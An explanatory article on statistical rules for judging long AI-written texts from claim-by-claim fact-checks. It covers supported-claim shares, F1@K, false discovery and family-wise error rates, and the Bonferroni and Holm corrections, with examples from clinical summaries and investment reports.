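# Turning claim-by-claim fact-checks into a verdict on a long AI-written text

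## From checked claims to a verdict on the whole text

Claim-by-claim fact-checking breaks a long text written by a large language model into separate statements, checks each one against evidence and returns a list of results. Researchers use it to compare and train models, and some firms use it to check the reports they get from AI systems. A reader usually has to decide whether to rely on the whole text, reject it or pass it to a person for a closer look. The list of results does not settle that decision, and there are several competing rules for turning the list into a verdict.

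A long text can need correction even when most of its claims are supported. *DealsFlow* (Tang and Carson, 2026) describes a system that writes reports on start-ups for a British investment fund. Two reviewers checked all 240 claims that cited a source in 20 of its reports, and found 84.2% fully supported and 93.3% at least partly supported. Yet 14 of the 20 reports needed at least one correction. Of the 29 corrections, 12 toned down an overstated or partly supported claim and 8 removed or replaced an unsupported one. Another 6 added something important that the report had left out, which checking only the claims in the report could not have caught.

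### The pipeline

*VERIFASTSCORE* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual sequence of extracting the claims, retrieving evidence for each, and marking each as supported or unsupported.

In the first step, extraction, a language model rewrites the text as short statements that make sense on their own, with names in place of pronouns. VeriScore, an earlier system on which Rajendhran and colleagues build, keeps only statements about events or states that a reliable outside source could confirm, and drops opinions, advice and hypotheticals. The unit can also be a whole sentence. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) keeps sentences intact and labels a sentence contradicted or inconclusive if any part of it is. The same text can therefore yield 20 units or 60, depending on the unit chosen, which changes every figure that depends on the number of claims.

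The evidence often comes from a web search for each claim, but some methods use no outside source. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, ask the model the original question several times and measure how far the new answers agree with the claim. This shows how consistent the model is, but a model can repeat the same mistake.

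The checker then gives the claim a score. In the scheme of Bouchard and colleagues, scores range from 0 to 1, with higher scores for claims that are more likely to be correct, and the system flags any claim that scores below a threshold. Raising the threshold catches more false claims but also flags more true ones. The last step is to combine the scores into one number for the whole text, for instance by averaging them, and compare that number with a second threshold to reach a verdict.

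All this takes a lot of computing. Rajendhran and colleagues count about 60 model calls and searches, taking roughly 100 seconds, for VeriScore to check an average answer of 14 sentences and 23 claims. Newer systems merge the steps. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) trains a single model that groups related claims, searches only when its confidence is low and reuses what it finds. This cuts searches to three or four per text, but one misread source can now spoil the results for several claims. According to Huang and colleagues, one AI-written research report may contain hundreds of claims, and a single claim can take hours to verify by hand, so in practice the verdict on a long document has to rest on many quick, imperfect automated checks.

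### Misses, false alarms and the base rate

A checker can miss a false claim or raise a false alarm about a true one. The miss rate, which Zheng and colleagues call the False Support Rate, is the share of all false claims that the checker lets through. The false alarm rate is the share of all true claims that it flags. How much damage either rate does depends on the base rate, which is the share of all claims in the text that are false.

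*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports a "miss rate" of 3.2%, but this is the share of *accepted* claims that were wrong, not the share of wrong claims that the checker accepted. A very poor checker can do well on that measure when few claims are false. For example, if 1% of claims are false, a checker that accepts every true claim and nine out of ten false ones will still have fewer than 1% false claims among those it accepts.

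In a made-up example, a text contains 60 claims, each with a 5% chance of being false, and a checker flags 90% of the false claims and 5% of the true ones. To keep the arithmetic simple, the example assumes that neither the truth of one claim nor the checker's decision on it affects the others, which is often doubtful. The checker's 10% miss rate is generous, since Zheng and colleagues measured miss rates between about 36% and 97%. The 5% rate of false claims is also low compared with the data of Rajendhran and colleagues, where VeriScore marked 32% to 41% of claims as unsupported, although "unsupported" there includes claims for which the search found nothing useful.

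Averaged over many such texts, the counts are these:

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims | 2.85 (false alarms) | 54.15 | 57 |
| False claims | 2.70 | 0.30 (misses) | 3 |
| Total | 5.55 | 54.45 | 60 |

The checker flags about 5.6 claims per text, and 2.7 of those flags (49%) are correct. It judges about 90% of false claims and 95% of true ones correctly, but true claims outnumber false ones by 19 to 1, so it wrongly flags about as many true claims as it catches false ones. If 30% of claims were false, 89% of the same checker's flags would be correct.

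### Testing a claim in two directions

The standard statistical tool for this sort of decision is the hypothesis test. It starts from a presumption, called the null hypothesis. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. If the p-value falls below a level fixed in advance, often 5%, the tester rejects the null hypothesis. Rejecting a true null hypothesis is a type I error, and the level caps how often that happens.

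*The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar), which sets out the American Statistical Association's position, warns against the easy mistake of reading a p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. That reading would be far off in the 60-claim example, where the checker flags a true claim only 5% of the time, yet about half of the claims it flags are true.

A fact-checker can compute the p-value from a calibration set. Suppose people have confirmed 99 claims as true, and the checker has scored them all. A new claim scores 0.40, and nine of the 99 true claims scored as low or lower. Counting the new claim itself, its p-value is (9 + 1) / (99 + 1), or 0.10. If the new claim is true and comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to hold any of the 100 ranks, so it has a 5% chance of being among the lowest five. This claim ranks tenth from the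 bottom, so it is not flagged at the 5% level.

This is an audit, which assumes that the claim is true and tests whether there are grounds to flag it. A certification assumes that the claim is false and tests whether there are grounds to rely on it, so it needs a calibration set of false claims. If 29 of 99 false claims scored 0.40 or higher, the p-value is 0.30, and the claim is neither flagged nor certified. A careful system would send it to a person. A system with a single threshold has no such middle group, because it treats every unflagged claim as safe.

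Both directions are in use, so far mostly on whole answers rather than single claims. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025) run an audit in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*. Their null hypothesis is that a question is unlikely to draw a hallucination, meaning a confident but wrong answer, and they calibrate on questions that the model answers correctly. They define a false alarm as a correct answer that the method declares a hallucination.

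*Conformal Alignment* (Gui, Jin and Ren, 2024) certifies texts as good enough to use. In one application, a model writes reports on chest X-rays, and the null hypothesis is that a report falls short of a set standard of agreement with a human expert's report. A type I error here means selecting a bad report for use. The p-value differs slightly from the one above, because it counts the substandard calibration reports that scored at least as high as the new one but divides by the size of the whole calibration set, including the good reports. The guarantee is therefore that the probability that a report is bad *and* gets a p-value of at most 5% is at most 5%.

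A "false positive" thus means a good answer rejected in one paper and a bad answer approved in the other, and the meaning of "false discovery" reverses too. A reader can learn very little from a false positive rate of 5% without knowing whether the test presumed the answer was good or bad. The checker in the example has a type I error rate of 5% when used as an audit and 10% when used as a certification.

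### How errors add up over many claims

An error rate that is tolerable for one claim may not be for sixty. If a mistake happens with probability p on each claim (an ordinary probability here, not a p-value), a single claim escapes it with probability 1 − p. For independent claims these probabilities multiply, so all n claims escape with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one mistake is

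1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

*When Null Hypothesis Significance Testing Is Unsuitable for Research* gives the chance of at least one false positive among independent tests at the 5% level as 22.62% for five tests and 40.13% for ten. For sixty tests, the chance is 95.4%.

That figure applies twice to the example, because 5% is both the base rate of false claims and the checker's false alarm rate. The chance that a text contains no false claims is 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. If a text is wholly true, the checker still flags at least one claim 95.4% of the time, so rejecting every flagged text would reject nearly all the true ones. Greater accuracy per claim does not help much if the texts also get longer. A report of 300 claims, each with a 1% chance of being false, is free of error 4.9% of the time.

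The same formula can be tested on the investment reports, which averaged 12 cited claims each, with 15.8% of claims not fully supported. If errors were independent, about 87% of the reports should contain at least one such claim, but 70% needed correcting. The comparison is loose because Tang and Carson counted corrections, and some partly supported claims may not have led to one. Errors concentrated in a few reports would also lower the share of reports needing correction.

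With many tests, "the error rate" can mean several things. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, sort the outcomes into a two-by-two table like the one above, with true and false null hypotheses in the rows and the tester's decisions in the columns. Three quantities follow from this table, where R is the number of null hypotheses rejected and V is the number rejected wrongly.

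- The family-wise error rate (FWER) is the probability that V is at least 1, that is, of making any wrong rejection at all.
- The false discovery proportion (FDP) is V/R, the wrong share of the rejections in one particular text. It counts as zero if there are no rejections.
- The false discovery rate (FDR) is the average of that proportion over many texts.

The word "discovery" for a rejected hypothesis comes from an earlier paper by the statistician Branko Soric. The FDR cannot exceed the FWER, because V/R is zero when there are no errors and at most 1 otherwise. The two are equal if every null hypothesis is true, but the FDR can be much lower if some are false.

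Applied to the example, with every claim that escapes a flag treated as certified, the definitions give very different results in the two directions:

| | Audit | Certification |
|---|---|---|
| Presumption about each claim | true | false |
| A "discovery" is | a flag | a certified claim |
| Expected discoveries (R) | 5.55 | 54.45 |
| Expected false discoveries (V) | 2.85 true claims flagged | 0.30 false claims certified |
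| FDR | 51% | 0.55% |
| FWER | 94.6% | 26% |

(The audit's FWER is a little under 95.4% because the average text has only 57 true claims to raise a false alarm about.)

Benjamini and Hochberg think the choice between the FWER and the FDR depends on how errors affect the overall conclusion. The FWER matters when one wrong inference is likely to make that conclusion wrong, as when researchers test several new treatments against a standard one and pick a single winner. If a trial compares two treatments on many separate outcomes, the overall conclusion can survive a few errors, and they consider controlling the FWER needlessly strict. A similar distinction applies to texts. One false step may invalidate a chain of reasoning, but a survey of forty companies is still useful if one headcount is wrong. Researchers who flag side effects in clinical trials also differ on which rate to use. Of the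 error-controlling methods in the review *Statistical methods leveraging the hierarchical structure of adverse events for signal detection*, five target the FDR, one the FDP and one the FWER.

### Deleting the flagged claims

If an editor deletes every flagged claim and publishes the rest, on average 54.45 claims remain, of which 0.30 (0.55%) are false, and 2.85 true claims are lost. The chance that at least one false claim remains is much higher, at 26%, because each of the 60 original claims has a 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005 probability of being both false and missed, and 1 − 0.995⁶⁰ ≈ 0.26.

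The expected false share of 0.55% and the 26% chance of at least one false claim are consistent, because both follow from an average of 0.30 false claims per edited text. About 74% of the edited texts contain no false claim, 22% contain exactly one and 4% contain more. In a text with one, the false share is about 1.8%. The 0.55% is an average across all the edited texts, and no single text has that share. For a text of 600 claims, the expected share would still be 0.55%, but the chance of at least one remaining error would be 95%.

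The cardiology study gives a real example of this residue. An expert reviewed 100 claims that the checker had accepted and found 5 wrong. After correcting for how they drew the sample, the researchers estimated that 3.2% of all accepted claims were wrong, or about 452 out of 14,274, with an uncertainty range of 95 to 963. At that rate, if errors are independent, an answer with 20 accepted claims has a 48% chance of containing at least one error. None of the five wrong claims was made up. Two gave the threshold for a rapid heart rhythm as 175 beats per minute when the guideline has 170, and another turned a Class IIa recommendation into the stronger Class I. Whether errors of this size should make an answer fail is a medical judgment that the error rate can't settle.

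There are four main views on how to reach the verdict. The simplest is to report the share of claims that are supported, here more than 99%, and let the reader decide. A stricter view accepts no false claims, so a text with a 26% chance of containing one fails. A third view allows a limited share of false claims and would pass the text, because an average of 0.55% is below almost any limit a publisher would choose. The fourth bases the verdict on the weakest or most serious claim. On this view neither the 0.55% nor the 26% is enough, because a wrong drug dose and a wrong founding date each count as one false claim in 54.

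## Reporting the share of claims that are supported

The most common rule divides the number of supported claims by the number of claims checked, so a text with 57 supported claims out of 60 scores 95%. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) applied this rule to AI-written biographies, and most later systems use the same fraction or add something to it.

Min and colleagues chose a proportion because long texts are usually part right and part wrong. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. Under a rule that requires support for every part, a text that is two-thirds right and one that is a tenth right both score zero, while the share of supported claims gives them 66.7% and 10%.

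A proportion also uses the result for every claim. If the checker wrongly flags one claim in 60, the share falls by 1.7 points, whereas the same error can reverse an all-or-nothing verdict. Length alone doesn't lower the expected share either. If 5% of a model's claims are false, the expected share is 95% for a text of 10 claims and for one of 600, while the chance that the text contains no false claim falls from 60% to almost zero. Min and colleagues found more errors towards the end of a biography than at its start, so a longer text may still score lower, but only because a larger fraction of it is wrong.

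### From FActScore to F1@K

Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people. Annotators split each biography into short facts, starting from a draft list that a model had made, and a second group checked the facts against Wikipedia. This cost about $4 per biography. If a text contains N facts and the source supports S of them, its score, called precision, is

P = S / N.

A model's FActScore is the average of P over all the texts it wrote. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. Min and colleagues then automated the checking, which gave scores within two percentage points of the human ones, and ran it on 6,500 biographies from 13 more models.

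The method assumes that nobody can reasonably dispute whether the source supports a fact, that all facts matter equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, repeats these assumptions. The first and third hold fairly well for biographies checked against Wikipedia, but the assumption that all facts matter equally is harder to accept for any kind of text.

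Precision alone rewards a model for writing very little, as Min and colleagues acknowledged. SAFE, a system that Wei and colleagues released in 2024, therefore added a measure of recall, meaning how much of the wanted information the text supplies. It needs a target K, the number of supported claims that a full answer should contain:

R_K = min(S / K, 1)

F1@K = 2 × P × R_K / (P + R_K)

F1@K is the harmonic mean of precision (P) and recall (R_K), so it is low if either of them is low. It is zero if no claim is supported. If K is 40, an answer with 10 claims, all supported, has P = 1 and R_K = 0.25, so its F1@K is 0.5 / 1.25 = 0.40. An answer with 60 claims, 54 of them supported, has P = 0.9 and R_K = 1, so it scores 1.8 / 1.9 = 0.95. If K is 10 instead, the short answer scores 1 and the long one still scores 0.95.

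The score therefore depends heavily on how K is chosen. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) set K for each type of question to the median number of claims their system extracted from all the models' answers. In *FaStfact*, Wan, Tan and colleagues (2025) object that this is circular, because K then depends on the extractor and on which models are compared. They also object that raising S above K has no effect on the score, so a model can keep adding trivial facts without penalty.

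Rajendhran and colleagues changed the recall term in VeriFastScore, their faster successor to VeriScore, to count all extracted claims towards K, including unsupported ones, so adding false claims can raise an answer's score. With K at 40, an answer of 20 true claims scores 0.67 under either definition. Adding 10 false claims lowers its score to 0.57 under VeriScore's formula but raises it to 0.71 under VeriFastScore's.

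Wan and colleagues replaced K with K′, the number of claims that human annotators think an extractor should find in that particular answer. Their recall term is

R_K′ = 2 / (1 + e^(γ|S − K′|)),

where γ sets how steeply the score drops as S moves away from K′ in either direction. This penalises an extractor that counts the same fact several times. But because the annotators count K′ from the answer itself, a short answer that omits most of what the reader needs can still get full marks for recall. Their measure also needs human annotation for every text, so it suits a benchmark better than daily use.

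Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) returned to the plain share of supported claims, without a target count, in *VeriFact*. Their system compares a summary of a hospital stay with the patient's records and reports the percentages of claims that the records support, do not support or do not address. They suggest that software could use these scores to accept a summary, or reject and revise it, before a clinician sees it. This would use a measure designed for comparing models to judge a single text.

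### Averaging texts or pooling claims

Averaging the shares of several texts can give a very different figure from pooling their claims. Suppose one text has 10 claims, of which 5 are supported, and another has 90 claims, all supported. The average of the two shares is (50% + 100%) / 2 = 75%. Pooling the claims gives 95 out of 100, or 95%. The average is the expected share in a text picked at random, and the pooled figure is the chance that a claim picked at random is supported.

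FActScore and VeriScore average over texts. The 84.2% for the investment reports in the previous section was calculated by pooling all 240 claims, so reports with more citations count for more. The false discovery rate is by definition an average over texts, so pooling can give the wrong value if long texts have a different error rate from short ones. Neither kind of average shows that one of the two texts in the example is half wrong. A publisher who has to accept or reject individual texts would learn more from the number of texts in which the share of supported claims falls below some minimum.

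FActScore leaves out refusals. ChatGPT declined to write 14.2% of the biographies, and counting each refusal as a zero would lower its score from 58.3% to 50.0%.

### How precise the share is for one text

If a perfect checker examines every claim in a text, the share for that text has no sampling error. Uncertainty enters when the 60 claims are a sample from a much longer report, or when the reader wants to know how reliable the model is in general. The simplest textbook interval, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), works badly near 100%. For 57 supported claims out of 60 it runs from 89.5% to 100.5%. The Wilson interval avoids this:

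(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 57 supported claims out of 60 (p = 0.95, n = 60, z = 1.96), the 95% confidence interval runs from 86% to 98%. For 59 out of 60, it runs from 91% to 99.7%. The intervals overlap so much that the difference is poor evidence that one model is more reliable than the other. With 100 such texts, or 6,000 claims in total, the interval around 95% shrinks to about half a percentage point on either side. These figures assume that errors occur independently and that the checker is always right. Correcting for the checker's mistakes is a separate step.

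Averaging also cancels many of the mistakes that a checking system makes on single texts. Rajendhran and colleagues found that scores from VeriFastScore and VeriScore had a correlation of 0.94 for whole models but only 0.80 for individual texts. Both systems are automatic, so these correlations measure how well they agree with each other, not how often they are right.

Wan and colleagues had people check 400 answers. The average human score (0.792) and their own system's average (0.780) were close largely because the system's errors cancelled out. It scored biographies too high, at 0.677 against a human score of 0.522, and a set of open-ended questions and essays too low, at 0.774 against 0.889. The share of supported claims can rank models well and still be a poor basis for accepting one particular text.

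### One grave error among sixty claims

The main objection to the share is that it treats all claims alike. A medical text with 59 correct claims out of 60 scores 98%, even if the other one lists a drug dose ten times too high.

Chung and colleagues give a real example of the problem. Their system found support for 27 of the 30 claims in an AI-written summary of a 77-year-old man's hospital stay, a score of 90%. The summary mentioned vomiting on arrival, which does not appear in the records. It also said he was intubated (had a breathing tube put into his windpipe) because of worsening septic shock, but the nursing notes show that staff intubated him for a procedure. Each of these claims lowers the score by the same 3.3 points, though a doctor reading the summary would probably care much more about the wrong reason for intubation.

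A defender of the share can reply that it was never meant to replace the list of errors. Chung and colleagues' score sheet includes an explanation of each unsupported claim next to the percentages, so the doctor can see the mistake about the intubation. Equal weights are also easy to understand and reproduce, whereas any other weighting requires someone to decide how much each claim matters. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes judgments about which claims are worth checking as subjective, including judgments based on potential harm.

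Reporting the share of supported claims works well if a person also reads the list of claims, or if the aim is to compare models that make similar kinds of mistakes. It works much less well if software accepts every text above a threshold. A 95% threshold allows 3 false claims in a text of 60 claims and 30 in a text of 600, whatever those claims are about. One remedy is to weight claims by severity, which belongs with the rules that let the most serious claim decide the verdict.

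Another remedy is to publish a second number. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on models released that August, gives both the percentage of claims with a factual error and the percentage of responses with at least one. Models can rank differently on the two measures. In OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart of older models, o3 had a slightly lower percentage of incorrect claims than GPT-4o (12.7% against 12.9%), but more of its responses contained a major incorrect claim (22.0% against 20.6%). Length may be part of the reason, since o3 also made more correct claims per response (7.7 against 6.8).

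### What counts as one claim

All these figures depend on how the extractor splits the text into claims. One of the biographies in Min and colleagues' study gives November 2023 as the date the fighter Glover Teixeira became an American citizen, but Wikipedia gives November 2020. Taken as one claim, the sentence scores 0 out of 1. If the extractor instead splits it into three claims (that he became a citizen, that it happened in a November, and that the year was 2023), it scores 2 out of 3.

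Splitting a sentence into claims has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson split "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" into one claim for each state, then point out that an extractor could go on to "California has implemented a ban" and even "California exists". *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) reports that different ways of splitting the same biographies led to different numbers of claims and different FActScores, and that a higher score did not mean the splitting was better.

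Chung and colleagues tested fact-checking by sentence and by short claim on the same hospital summaries, which yielded 4,182 sentences and 9,108 claims. For the AI-written summaries, clinicians agreed with one another more often about claims (88.5% against 84.7% for sentences), but the automatic checker matched the clinicians' consensus more often on sentences (92.7% against 88.8% for claims).

**Repetition** inflates the count without adding information. *Core* (2024) gives the example of a biography of Joe Biden that repeats "Biden is a human" ten times and gets a perfect score. It proposes counting only a core set of informative claims that do not repeat one another. An extractor can also create repetition that was not in the text. SAFE extracted four claims from a single description of a museum: that Longwood House is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best Napoleonic museums, and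 one of the best in the world. Wan and colleagues checked 57 claims that SAFE extracted from one 19-sentence answer and found 39 cases of faulty extraction, many of them repetitions. Reports with an introduction and a summary are especially prone to repetition because their main points appear two or three times. If a main point is false, repeating it artificially lowers the share of supported claims.

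Sentences that nobody can check also affect the share. FActScore keeps irrelevant facts in the total and counts them as failures. For PerplexityAI, which often copied irrelevant search results, 64.9% of the output was supported, 11.1% was unsupported, 14.8% was irrelevant, and the rest was refusals. Leaving out the irrelevant facts would raise its score from 71.5% to about 85%.

VeriScore leaves out uncheckable content when it extracts claims. Song and colleagues found that it extracted 2.31 claims per sentence from passages in the style of recent non-fiction books, but 0.03 from short stories. Three people compared its claim lists with SAFE's on eight kinds of text and preferred SAFE's in 26 of 360 judgments. They were asked to choose the list with the most checkable and the least uncheckable content, which is what VeriScore was built to produce. The test did not measure how much checkable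 content VeriScore had left out.

Losing a claim's context can reverse the result. In an example from Metropolitansky and Larson, the original statement is that John Smith supported government regulation in a podcast about electric cars. The extractor shortens this to "John Smith supports government regulations". A search may then show that he opposes regulation of something else, and the checker marks a correct statement as false.

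To find out how often this matters, they used a language model to add the missing context to each extracted claim, then searched and checked again. With Google, the result changed for between 11.5% and 13.0% of claims, depending on the extractor, though some of these changes may have occurred because the new search found different pages. Between 6.5% and 7.4% of claims lost their support once the context was restored, while 4.5% to 5.9% gained it. These changes mostly cancel out in the share of supported claims, which is one to three points higher without the context, but they still matter to a reader who wants to know which claims are wrong.

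### Claims that the extractor misses or invents

A false claim that never reaches the checker cannot lower the score. Metropolitansky and Larson ran their own extractor, Claimify, and three others on answers from Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Claimify first removes uncheckable content and then sets aside any sentence whose meaning it cannot settle from the context. They measured how many claims each extractor produced, how many of these really followed from the text, and how the extractors treated the individual details in each sentence:

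| Extractor | Claims | Claims that follow from the text | Checkable details included | Uncheckable details left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% |
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% |

VeriScore extracts claims conservatively and misses a lot. DnD catches nearly everything, but about 3,000 of its claims do not follow from the text, so the extractor's errors may be counted against the writer. Claimify has the best balance in this test, but its developers designed the test and used a language model for most of the judging. They reviewed samples by hand and agreed with 97% of the judgments about which details the claims included.

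Chung and colleagues found an invented claim of this kind. An AI-written summary listed several tests, then several conditions the tests had ruled out. The extractor paired them wrongly and produced the claim that an ultrasound of the heart showed no infection around the eyes, though such a scan could not detect one.

Wan and colleagues also looked for claims that VeriScore had missed and found far fewer, between 9.5% and 18.7% of the number extracted, depending on which model had written the answers. The two studies used different texts and units. One counted details within sentences, while the other asked a language model to list missing claims. Even the lower estimates leave a lot of room for error. If an extractor finds 60 claims, 57 of them supported, and misses another 11, the true share is between 80% (if all 11 are unsupported) and 96% (if all 11 are supported).

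Zheng and colleagues compared extracted claims with reference lists. They scored each extractor by the harmonic mean of the share of its claims that match the list and the share of listed claims that it found. On the test data from VeriFastScore, their own system, EAVer, scored 81.5 out of 100, VeriScore 77.5 and FActScore 59.4. On Wan and colleagues' human-annotated answers, EAVer scored 74.2, VeriScore 46.6 and FActScore 31.0. Zheng and colleagues attribute the drops for VeriScore and FActScore to extractors that split the text too finely or produce repeated claims.

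The first comparison favors VeriScore, because VeriScore produced the reference lists in that data. In the second, little of EAVer's lead comes from its special training. The small general-purpose model that Zheng and colleagues built it from scored 71.8 there without that training, by reading the whole answer at once. The matching could also miss paraphrases, because it compared strings of characters. When Rajendhran and colleagues tested their own system, 23.7% of claims and labels matched the reference exactly, but 71.6% matched when a language model allowed for differences in wording.

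None of these scores measures what the writer left out, such as the missing points that reviewers had to add to the investment reports. F1@K penalises an answer for having too few supported claims, but it counts a trivial claim as much as an important one.

### Which rules depend on the count

Suppose one extractor finds 20 claims in a text, one of which is false. A second extractor splits 10 of the true claims into three parts each, which gives 40 claims from the same text.

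| | 20 claims | 40 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Share supported | 95% | 97.5% |
| Error allowed per claim, if a total of 5% is divided equally | 0.25% | 0.125% |
| Chance of at least one false alarm, at 5% per true claim | 62% | 86% |
| Contains a false claim | yes | yes |

Splitting a supported claim into several supported parts can raise the share of supported claims even though the text has not changed. It can also help a text pass a rule that allows a limited share of false claims, because each extra true claim makes room for more false ones. A correction that divides the permitted error among the claims becomes stricter as their number grows, so the checker needs stronger evidence for each part. Splitting does not change whether the text contains a false claim, so in principle it does not affect a rule that allows none. In practice, that rule relies on the checker's flags, and more claims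 mean more chances of a false alarm. The 86% is probably too high, since a checker is likely to treat three parts of one sentence in much the same way.

The extractor can even remove a false claim by splitting a sentence in the wrong place. The hospital summary said that staff intubated the patient because of worsening septic shock. If the extractor splits this into "the patient had worsening septic shock" and "the patient was intubated", both claims can be true. The error was in the word "because", which the split drops before the checker sees it.

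A threshold for the share is therefore meaningful only for the extractor it was set for. In Metropolitansky and Larson's test, DnD produced 3.7 times as many claims as VeriScore, so a text that gives 60 claims with DnD would give about 16 with VeriScore. If one claim in each list is false, the text scores 98% with DnD and 94% with VeriScore, so a publisher with a 95% threshold would accept the text using DnD but reject it using VeriScore.

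## Testing each claim more strictly so that no false one passes

When a text is scored by its share of supported claims, one false claim in 60 lowers the score by less than two points. A stricter standard is to trust a text only if the checker certifies nothing false in it. This calls for certification rather than an audit, and it means limiting the family-wise error rate (FWER), which here is the chance of certifying even one false claim.

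### Texts in which one false claim is too many

Stricter testing of each claim makes most sense where readers act on single claims. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease* warns that one invented drug interaction or contraindication could change what a doctor prescribes. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a study by Asgari and colleagues of 12,999 sentences from AI-written clinical notes. Clinicians found hallucinations in 1.47% of the sentences and judged that 44% of those could affect diagnosis or treatment. At these rates, if errors are independent, about a third of 60-sentence notes would contain at least one serious error.

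A single invented precedent can mislead a court, even among many real ones. According to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*, a New York federal judge imposed case-terminating sanctions on a lawyer whose filings contained false AI-generated citations and ordered him to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered them.

The view also suits arguments whose conclusion needs every premise, such as a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) compares two ways of calculating confidence in the conclusion. The first adds up the doubts about the premises and subtracts the total from 1, and the second multiplies the confidence in each premise. In the paper's example, the doubts add up to more than 1, so the first method gives a confidence of zero, while the second gives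 a small positive number. With 60 premises, each held with 95% confidence, the results would be zero and 4.6%. To reach 95% confidence in the conclusion by either method, each of the 60 premises would need about 99.9%.

A rule that rejects a text for any false claim also rejects texts whose only errors are harmless. *Benchmarking publicly accessible large language models for English-language patient-facing acute pancreatitis information* examined 120 answers from five models. Sixteen answers contained a factual inaccuracy. The number per model ranged from none of 24 for GPT-5.4 Thinking to nine of 24 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Raters found a safety risk in only seven answers and judged all of those risks low.

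### Three corrections applied to ten claims

Suppose a checker computes a p-value for each of ten claims, each time testing the hypothesis that the claim is false. A small p-value means that few false claims would score as high as this one did.

| Claim | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.0050 | 0.0056 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.0050 | 0.0063 |
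| 4 | 0.012 | 0.0050 | 0.0071 |
| 5 | 0.018 | 0.0050 | 0.0083 |
| 6 | 0.027 | 0.0050 | 0.0100 |
| 7 | 0.041 | 0.0050 | 0.0125 |
| 8 | 0.09 | 0.0050 | 0.0167 |
| 9 | 0.30 | 0.0050 | 0.0250 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.0050 | 0.0500 |

Without any correction, a 5% test certifies the first seven claims. But each false claim has up to a 5% chance of passing such a test, so with ten independent false claims, the chance that at least one passes can reach 40%.

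The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of claims. With ten claims and a permitted error of 5%, each claim needs a p-value of at most 0.05 / 10 = 0.005 to pass, and only two meet that threshold. The correction works because the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities (Boole's inequality). If each false claim has at most a 0.5% chance of passing, the chance that any false claim passes is at most 5%, even if all ten are false.

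This limit holds even if the claims are dependent, because adding the probabilities already covers the worst case, in which no two errors happen together. The chance of at least one error is 5% in that case, 4.9% if the errors are independent, and 0.5% if they always happen together. This is useful for fact-checking, where several errors can come from the same misread source.

The permitted error need not be split equally among the claims. *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), guidance from the US drug regulator, the FDA, for trials that measure several outcomes, gives an example that splits it among four outcomes in the proportions 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The trial's designers must choose the proportions in advance. A publisher could also set unequal shares in advance and give claims about drug doses a smaller share, which would make them harder to certify.

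The Šidák correction, named after the statistician Zbyněk Šidák, uses the exact formula for independent tests. Setting 1 − (1 − a)¹⁰ equal to 0.05 gives a threshold of

a = 1 − 0.95^(1/10) = 0.00512,

which again certifies two claims. The gain over Bonferroni is tiny, and for 60 claims the thresholds are 0.000855 and 0.000833. The Šidák threshold is also safe if the tests tend to err together, but the error rate can exceed 5% if an error on one claim makes errors on others less likely.

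Holm (1979), in *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, improved on Bonferroni without adding any assumptions. His procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05 / 10, the second with 0.05 / 9, the third with 0.05 / 8 and so on, until a p-value exceeds its threshold. That claim and all those after it remain uncertified. In the table, 0.001 and 0.004 pass, but 0.008 is above 0.00625, so Holm's procedure also certifies two claims. If the third p-value were 0.006, it would certify three, one more than Bonferroni.

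The thresholds can rise without raising the error rate. Suppose m of the claims are false. Before the procedure certifies its first false claim, it has certified only true ones, so all m false claims remain and the threshold is at most 0.05 / m. By Boole's inequality, the chance that any of the m false claims has a p-value that low is at most 5%. *The sequential rejection principle of familywise error control* (2012) extends this reasoning to a broad class of step-by-step procedures, again without further assumptions about how the tests depend on one another.

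Holm's procedure certifies everything that Bonferroni does and sometimes more, so Holm recommended using it wherever people used Bonferroni. The gain is largest when many claims are clearly true, because each claim that passes makes the test less strict for the rest. In one of his examples, restated in terms of claims, four of ten are false, four are obviously true and two are true but harder to confirm. Holm's procedure certifies both of the harder claims 56.5% of the time, compared with 43.9% for Bonferroni.

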